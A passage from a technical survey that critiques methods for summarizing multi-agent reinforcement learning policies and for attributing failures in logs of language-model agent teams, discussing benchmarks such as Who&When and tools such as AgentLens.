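| 25–27 | all attack enemy 2 | attack enemy 2 |
| 28–30 | three attack enemy 2, one drives east | (merged with the entry above) |

The 2026 paper gives the same sequence for 4t1sp, with the enemies renumbered, and interprets it as the tanks backing away from the enemy, spreading out, backing away again, advancing, and then destroying the enemies one at a time. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues call this last tactic focus fire in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) and consider it an important technique in StarCraft combat. The sequence reduces thirty joint actions to eight entries, and the order in which the tanks pick their targets is easy to see.

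The summary does not show which tanks went south and which went north. The memory stores that information, but the selection step discards it. Readers could not use such a summary to answer the questions Boggess and colleagues asked their participants, such as which robots are most likely to do a task.

### Cooperation between agents that act differently

Teams often cooperate by doing different things, but the selection rule uses agreement as a sign of cooperation. Wai and colleagues describe the actions the rule keeps as critical to coordination and the ones it drops as sparse individual actions.

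Suppose two robots drive right along a corridor for ten steps. For the next ten, the first robot stands on a plate that holds a door open while the second drives through. Then both drive right for another ten. With M = 2, the middle window has no shared action, so the program drops it. The other two windows are now adjacent in the list and have the same pattern, so the second step merges them. The summary becomes "right, steps 1 to 30", which is false for the middle ten steps, which mattered most. The only clue would be the entry's count of two windows in an interval long enough for three, and the published tables leave out the counts.

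Similar situations exist in VMAS, the simulator that provides Balance and Joint Passage. *VMAS* (Bettini, Kortvelesy and colleagues, 2022) includes a task called Give Way, in which two robots start in front of each other's goals and one has to pull into a narrow space in the middle to let the other past. Robots that acted separately but shared one set of network parameters failed this task. The teams that solved it had either a separate network for each robot or one controller for both. The robots must act differently at the critical moment, so M = 2 would remove that moment. In another task, Dropout, only one robot has to reach the goal, and because movement uses energy, the best team sends only the closest. For a team of three, the summary would show the two robots that wait and omit the one that reaches the goal. The MEASE paper tests neither task.

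The published Balance strategy does not follow the rule, so we can use it to check the rule on real data. With three robots, two or more robots can share at most one action per window, yet nine of the ten windows list two or three actions. Two successive windows also list the same pair of actions without being merged. The table probably shows the typical events before MASA. If so, each robot does something different in three of the ten windows, and M = 2 would delete those windows. Different pushes at the two ends of the platform may be what keeps it level and stops the ball from rolling off.

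Joint Passage is harder still, because with a team of two and M = 2, MEASE keeps only the windows in which both robots do the same thing. *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a related task in which a rigid bar connects two robots of different sizes, and the larger robot has to take the larger of two gaps. Turning such a bar requires its ends to move in different directions. Wai and colleagues give the number of categories for Joint Passage, but no strategy.

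The user can set M anywhere from 1 to the size of the team, which offers one way around the problem. Setting M = 1 keeps everything, so it also removes the filter that makes the summary short. The researchers do not compare different values of M or discuss agents in complementary roles.

They do assume that the agents are identical, which in the 2023 paper means that all agents can perform the same types of action. This makes "the same action" well defined, which it might not be for a drone and a ground vehicle. But agreement still doesn't measure cooperation, because the two robots in Give Way can be physically identical and still need different roles.

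With M = 2, the rule would also err by reporting shared behavior among robots acting independently, especially in large teams. If four tanks each chose one of four directions at random, at least two would match in about 91 percent of windows (1 − 24/256). With five or more tanks, at least two would always match. M would therefore have to increase with the size of the team.

In the longer mission, 4t8sp, the 2024 paper condenses a winning run of 254 steps into 26 entries. From step 77 onward, every entry pairs a direction with "no-op", meaning no operation. Samvelyan and colleagues explain that only dead units in this benchmark can take the no-op action, so it doesn't mean that a unit is waiting. If 4t8sp works the same way, the team had lost two of its four tanks by step 77, and the other two drove on to the target together. The extraction rule keeps "no-op" because the two destroyed tanks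 take the same action. If the team had lost a third tank, the summary would have kept "no-op" and dropped the last tank's route to the target.

An interaction term would keep the moments at the door and in the passing place, but computing it requires Q-values or a simulator. MEASE needs only recorded actions, so it can summarize a team even when nobody has access to its networks.

### Running the summary as a script

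To test fidelity, Wai and colleagues had the tanks carry out the extracted sequence in the original game, in ten runs of 1,000 episodes. They compared this script with the QMIX team and with three altered scripts:

| Team | Win rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 93.7% (± 3.4) | 19.53 |
| Script from the summary | 93.2% (± 1.1) | 19.59 |
| Step 4 changed from "south, north" to "west, north" | 88.1% (± 1.2) | 19.26 |
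| Step 8 changed from "west" to "north, west" | 69.9% (± 2.0) | 18.03 |
| No spreading out | 19.8% (± 3.9) | 14.30 |

The script's win rate was 93 percent, which the abstract confusingly describes as 93 percent of the original policy's performance. The QMIX team's win rate was 93.7 percent, so the script achieved about 99.5 percent of the original performance, and the difference is well within the variation between runs. The altered steps all come from the 4t1sp strategy, so the result appears to apply only to that scenario.

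The researchers' method for turning the summary into a script is less clear. "South and north" does not specify which tank goes where, so someone must have assigned the directions, perhaps from the typical events before the selection step. In that case, the script contains information that the reader of the summary does not have.

A fixed script also ignores everything that happens during the battle, so it can match the trained team only if the battle unfolds in nearly the same way each time. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) showed that this is common in the StarCraft benchmark. They trained agents that knew only their own identity and the current time step. These agents won as often as agents with normal observations on several maps, and failed to learn a good policy on only four of the 14 maps. The four-tank battle is not one of the 14, but the script's 93 percent win rate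 suggests that it also unfolds in nearly the same way each time.

The test therefore shows that the sequence is a good plan for this battle, but not that the summary captures how the tanks would respond if an enemy did something unexpected. A surrogate agent built from a policy graph can at least attempt to capture that. A win rate is also weak evidence of whether the script and the trained team behave alike. Balance would have been a more demanding test because its starting positions are random. The researchers rate its randomness as high and that of the StarCraft scenarios as low, but they report no script results for Balance.

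The altered scripts are more informative about which moments matter. Removing the spreading movement cut the win rate from 93 to 20 percent, so at least one moment when the tanks acted differently from one another was decisive. That moment stayed in the summary because the tanks split two and two. If three had gone south and one north, the entry would have been just "south", the same as if all four had gone south.

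The same procedure could replace the selection rule when a simulator is available. A program could change one window at a time, measure how much the win rate falls, and show the windows with the largest drops, whether or not the agents acted alike in them. This would resemble the method of Grushin and colleagues, who replace an agent's actions with random ones.

A script extracted from one team might also help train another. In a study of single agents, Blakeman and Mareschal (2022), in *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory*, used an episodic memory to pick out an agent's key decisions. The resulting short, readable explanation helped untrained agents learn faster, whichever learning algorithm they used. Wai and colleagues suggest that their sequences could speed up training through imitation, but have not tested this.

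### The study with 31 people

In the 2026 study, 31 people of different ages and with different amounts of experience of strategy games reviewed ten StarCraft episodes online, five from 4t1sp and five from 4t8sp. They watched each episode without an explanation and then again with one. They rated six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- **Clarity:** the explanation helps people understand the team's actions, and it is clear and easy to follow.
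- **Usefulness:** it contains accurate information, and it contains useful information.
- **Satisfaction:** people can trust and rely on it, and they are satisfied with its quality.

The median scores for 4t1sp were 3.9 for clarity and 3.8 for both usefulness and satisfaction. For 4t8sp they were 4.0 for clarity, 3.9 for usefulness and 3.8 for satisfaction. Participants mildly agreed with the statements on average, and the longer mission did not lower the scores.

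The study does not compare the method with any other. Wai and colleagues call the first viewing a baseline, but the paper reports no separate ratings for it, and all six statements are about an explanation, which participants had not yet seen. Because the explanation always came second, participants were also seeing the same episode for the second time, which would help them understand it even without an explanation. A control group that watched the plain video twice would separate the effect of the explanation from that of repeated viewing.

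None of the statements tests what people learned. Participants could judge accuracy only by comparing the list with the video, which would not tell them whether the list was typical of the team's other runs. The study also did not ask them to predict a move or say which tank did what. In the studies by Boggess and colleagues, ratings barely reflected gains in accuracy, so ratings are a poor substitute for such questions.

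The 2024 study, which used the same six questions, reported "agreement" of 86.67 percent for the four-tank battle and 83.33 percent for 4t8sp. These are probably the shares of game-question combinations whose ratings passed the researchers' threshold of 4, not shares of participants. Each scenario had five games and six questions, or 30 combinations, and the two figures match 26 and 25 out of 30.

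A simple experiment could test the selection rule. One group would see summaries made with M = 2, and another would see the full typical events for every tank. Both groups would then predict the team's next moves in episodes they had not seen. The point where the tanks spread out would be good to ask about, because the shorter summary leaves out which tank goes which way.

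## Choosing which steps to show from logs of language-model agents

A team of language-model agents usually works by exchanging messages. One agent might plan the work, another search the web and a third check the result, taking turns until one of them gives an answer, so each run leaves a long text log. The log has no Q-values for ranking its steps, and the number of messages an agent could have written at any point is practically unlimited. Two runs also rarely contain the same message, so a program can't count transitions for a policy graph without first grouping similar messages.

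Researchers have mostly studied a narrower problem called failure attribution, which means identifying which agent is responsible when a team fails at a task, and at which step.

### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the task and defined what to look for. Suppose that a run τ failed and that agent i made a mistake at step t. Keep everything before t, replace the mistake with a correct action, and adjust the later actions. Let Z be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. Then

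Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ with step t corrected) = 0, and otherwise 0

A mistake with Δ = 1 is a decisive error. If a run has several, the earliest counts as the cause.

This test takes the place of state importance. HIGHLIGHTS compares an agent's best action with its worst, while Δ compares the action the agent took with a correct one and has only two possible values. The test is also the opposite of perturbation tests, which replace an agent's action with a random one and measure the loss.

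The definition is vague about the later actions, which Zhang and colleagues adjust "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this removes every later mistake too. Correcting a harmless slip at the start would then turn almost any failure into a success, so the earliest mistake would nearly always be decisive. They probably mean that the other agents respond to the corrected step as they normally would, but finding that out requires running the team again.

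### Two errors that are harmful only together

Suppose a user asks how many kilometers of cycle path a city built in 2024. The correct answer is 62, and the log reads as follows:

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | asks for the figure and a check against the city's annual report |
| 2 | Searcher | reports 48 km, the figure for 2023 |
| 3 | Checker | approves 48 km without opening the report |
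| 4 | Writer | answers 48 km |

If the Searcher had found the right figure, skipping the check would have done no harm. If the Checker had opened the report, it would have replaced 48 with 62. Correcting either step would have made the run succeed, so both are decisive errors. Under the rule, the Searcher is to blame because its mistake came first.

A developer who reads "Searcher, step 2" would not learn that the team normally answers correctly despite this mistake. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the interaction term is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. It is negative, as it was for the two robots at the fire, because either agent can make up for the other's mistake.

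The distortion gets worse when developers add up many failures. If the Searcher picks the wrong year in 20 percent of runs and the Checker independently skips the report in 10 percent, the team fails in 2 percent of runs. Under the rule, the Searcher gets the blame for all of these failures, although halving either agent's error rate would halve them.

Some methods can name several agents. The prompt in *VerifyMAS* (2026) lets a language model list everyone who contributed to a failure, and *POIROT* (2026) predicts which components were at fault. Either could name both the Searcher and the Checker. But they would also name both if each error were enough to ruin the answer by itself, in which case the developer would have to fix both agents to prevent the failure. Telling these cases apart requires the outcomes of all four combinations of fixing or not fixing each agent.

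*DCFA* (2026) handles failures that no single correction can prevent by choosing the step whose correction reduces the failure most. It still selects only one step, and it can't distinguish between candidate steps if the only possible outcomes are success and failure.

### How well people and models find the step

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs for their benchmark, Who&When. The runs came from 126 teams that a program had assembled for particular questions and from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents. The tasks were real-world questions that often required browsing the web or reading files.

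Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling the failures. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their own labels and settled these by discussion. They worked from the logs and sometimes revisited the websites the agents had used, so each label is an informed opinion about what a correction would have changed.

The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. It was best at naming the agent when it read the whole log at once (53.5 percent correct). It was best at naming the step when it read step by step and stopped at the first mistake, but it was right only 14.2 percent of the time, compared with an average of 11.6 percent for picking a step at random. When it repeatedly chose the half of the log that contained the error, its accuracy was usually in between. On Magentic-One's logs, which run to as many as 130 steps, no method in the main comparison found more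 than 9 percent of the labeled steps. Counting answers within five steps of the label raised the best score to 43 percent.

The labels may be part of the problem. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three experts independently mark every step they thought contributed to the failure in 289 logs. All three agreed on only 16.2 percent of the steps that anyone marked, and 56.1 percent were marked by just one expert. In one of the paper's illustrations, one analyst expects the team to search the web first, while another thinks starting with code is fine.

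In and colleagues therefore rank the steps by the share of experts who marked them. This would suit a summary better than a single verdict, because a reader could see several steps and how much the experts disagreed about each one. They also ran language models several times and ranked steps by how often the models chose them. On Magentic-One's logs, the best model scored 0.44 on a measure of agreement with the experts' ranking, where 1 is perfect and random choice scored 0.13.

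They conclude that earlier studies found models poor at this task largely because the benchmarks allowed only one right answer. That may be true, but the results don't show how much of the difference comes from the labels, because their ranking score gives partial credit and most of their models are newer than GPT-4o.

### Tracing causes through the log

In *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) link each step to the later steps that used its output, then reverse the links to trace a failure back to its source. They describe the reversed links as pointing from cause to effect. But in their example, an agent that supplies bad data causes the agent that receives it to fail, so the original links already pointed from cause to effect.

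To find the responsible agent, the program multiplies each agent's Shapley value by the improvement expected if that agent had worked normally. It then scores each step by combining the step's estimated effect on the outcome, the expected gain from an ideal correction, and the confidence of the prediction. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the approach has limits when agents work in feedback loops or fail together, as the Searcher and the Checker would.

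Ma and colleagues report finding the right step in 36.2 percent of the logs from program-assembled teams and 18.2 percent of those from Magentic-One, compared with 25.5 and 7.0 percent for the best baseline. But the baseline figures are identical to those that Zhang and colleagues published for the whole benchmark, while Ma and colleagues set aside only a tenth of it, about 18 logs, for testing. The method and the baseline were therefore probably scored on different sets of logs.

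Their repair experiment is more informative. They took 50 failed runs, had GPT-4o revise the step their method identified as the cause of failure, and reran the team from there. The team succeeded 37.8 percent of the time, compared with 18.3 percent after a random change and 15.4 percent with no correction. They did not try repairs based on a simpler method's diagnoses, so the experiment shows that the diagnoses were useful but not that causal analysis was needed to produce them.

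The 15.4 percent also matters for the definition of a decisive error. If some failed runs succeed when the team simply tries again, as seems likely, one successful rerun does not prove that the corrected step was decisive. A developer would have to rerun the corrected and uncorrected versions many times and compare their success rates, which would give a graded score much like state importance.

### High scores on planted errors

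Other methods learn from labeled failures to recognize a faulty step. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) gives every step an error score without generating any text. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents each message by its words and short strings of letters, trains a program to score the faulty message above the others in the same run, and chooses the message with the highest score.

Duan and colleagues report 90.9 percent accuracy at finding the erroneous step on Who&When Pro, a much larger successor to Who&When. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark was built by planting an error in a successful run and keeping the result only if the team then failed, so the labels come from an intervention instead of an expert's opinion. On 218 failures that arose naturally, Duan and colleagues' method found 27.1 percent of the erroneous steps, against 11.0 percent for StepFinder.

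Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that planted errors can be easy to locate from traces they leave in the logs. For a text-game agent in Who&When Pro, the written reasoning stopped right after the planted error in 310 of 311 logs, so choosing the last step with any reasoning was 99.7 percent accurate. A simple classifier that processed each step separately found all 311 errors, while the language model GPT-4.1 found 58.8 percent.

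RecordRoute also scores each message separately by its wording, so its result on planted errors may depend heavily on such clues. On another benchmark, Xu and Gao's word-based classifier found 65.7 percent of planted errors but only 20.0 percent of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1 percent of planted errors and 54.5 percent of natural ones. A method that scores each message separately by its wording would have trouble with the cycle-path log, because "48 km" can be recognized as wrong only by comparing it with the annual report.

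*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) focuses on which steps the judging model should read. Its program starts from the final answer and works backward, following handoffs between agents and any numbers, names or phrases that recur. It keeps the connected steps in detail, replaces repeated passages with references and adds a brief outline of the whole run. In the cycle-path log, the program would link the Searcher, the Checker and the Writer through the number 48.

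Luo and colleagues reran ten earlier methods to compare with their own, using two language models on Who&When and on a benchmark whose logs average 156 steps. Their method was the most accurate in all four settings, beating the best alternative by 1.8 to 3.3 percentage points while processing 66 to 90 percent less text. The gain in accuracy is small, but the result suggests that much of a log can be removed without making the error harder to find. The same trail might help a person decide what to read, though Luo and colleagues did not test this. It would be least reliable when the important event is an omission, such as a warning that one agent never passed on, because an omission leaves no text to follow.

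### AgentLens and browsing without a failure

People sometimes want to explore a log without knowing what they are looking for. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *AgentLens*, built an early tool for this and tested it on a simulated town of 25 language-model agents who go about their day and talk to each other. It divides an agent's timeline into episodes as follows:

1. A language model writes a short description of what the agent is doing at each point in time.
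2. A second model turns each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The program slides two neighboring windows along the timeline and computes d = c(both windows) − c(left) − c(right), where c measures how much the descriptions in a stretch vary. A peak in d marks the point where one activity gives way to another.
4. When the user zooms in, the program divides the visible part again.

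In one example, it reduced the 4,000 time points of a writer's morning to five episodes. Zooming in split "dedicated writing" into five smaller episodes, including gathering ideas and brainstorming. It picks out moments when the activity changes, whether or not the change has consequences. It could therefore easily miss the Checker's approval in the cycle-path log, since checkers normally approve figures.

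The tool also suggests causes for events. When the log records that an agent retrieved a stored memory, the tool uses that record. Otherwise, it links an event to earlier events described in similar words. Similar wording only suggests a possible cause, because two agents who mention the same party may have heard about it separately.

Fourteen people used both AgentLens and a replay tool that showed the town on a map with text records. They answered questions about individual agents faster and more accurately with AgentLens. On the harder of two questions about why an agent did something, six people failed with the replay tool, and AgentLens cut the average time by 72 percent. Nine people used AgentLens to trace how a piece of news spread through the town, which nearly everyone considered impossible with the replay tool. Some of the advantage came from a search box that highlights when agents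 thought about a topic, so it is unclear from the study how much the division into episodes contributed. All the questions were about one recorded simulation, and none asked what the agents would do in another.

*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) introduces a more recent viewer for failure attribution, built to help people trace errors while labeling 88 failed runs.

### From one failed run to the whole team

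A policy summary has to cover what a team usually does, what it does rarely and how it succeeds, whereas failure attribution explains one run that went wrong. With the error rates assumed above, the cycle-path team's runs would divide like this:

| What happens | Share of runs | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right figure, report opened | 72% | correct |
| Wrong year, Checker corrects it | 18% | correct |
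| Right figure, report not opened | 8% | correct |
| Wrong year, report not opened | 2% | wrong |

A good summary would show one run of each kind and give its share of all runs. Failure attribution would examine only the last kind. It would miss the 18 percent of runs in which the Checker corrects the answer and the 8 percent in which the Checker doesn't do its job but the answer is still correct.

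Some research looks across many runs. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes MAST, a study that sorted the problems in more than 1,600 logs of agent teams into 14 types and found that breakdowns in coordination were as harmful as individual models' errors. The paper also cites a study of 120 single-agent runs that found recurring behaviors, such as repeating the same action in a loop. Developers can use categories like these to know what to look for, but someone still has to choose the runs that illustrate them.

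When Zhang and colleagues added up the attributions from each of three methods, all three correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible, even though the individual answers were often wrong. Random mistakes can cancel out in these totals, but the preference for the earliest error does not, because it skews every total toward the agents that act first.

*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* trains a model on 103 successful runs and then uses it to locate errors in failed ones. A model of what success normally looks like could perhaps also pick out a typical run for a summary, or a successful run that came close to failing.

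To build the table above from real logs, a program would have to recognize from the text whether the Checker opened the report. A language model could probably label every run for this, but only if someone thought to ask it to. Policy graphs have a similar limit, since they can show only the predicates that someone has defined.
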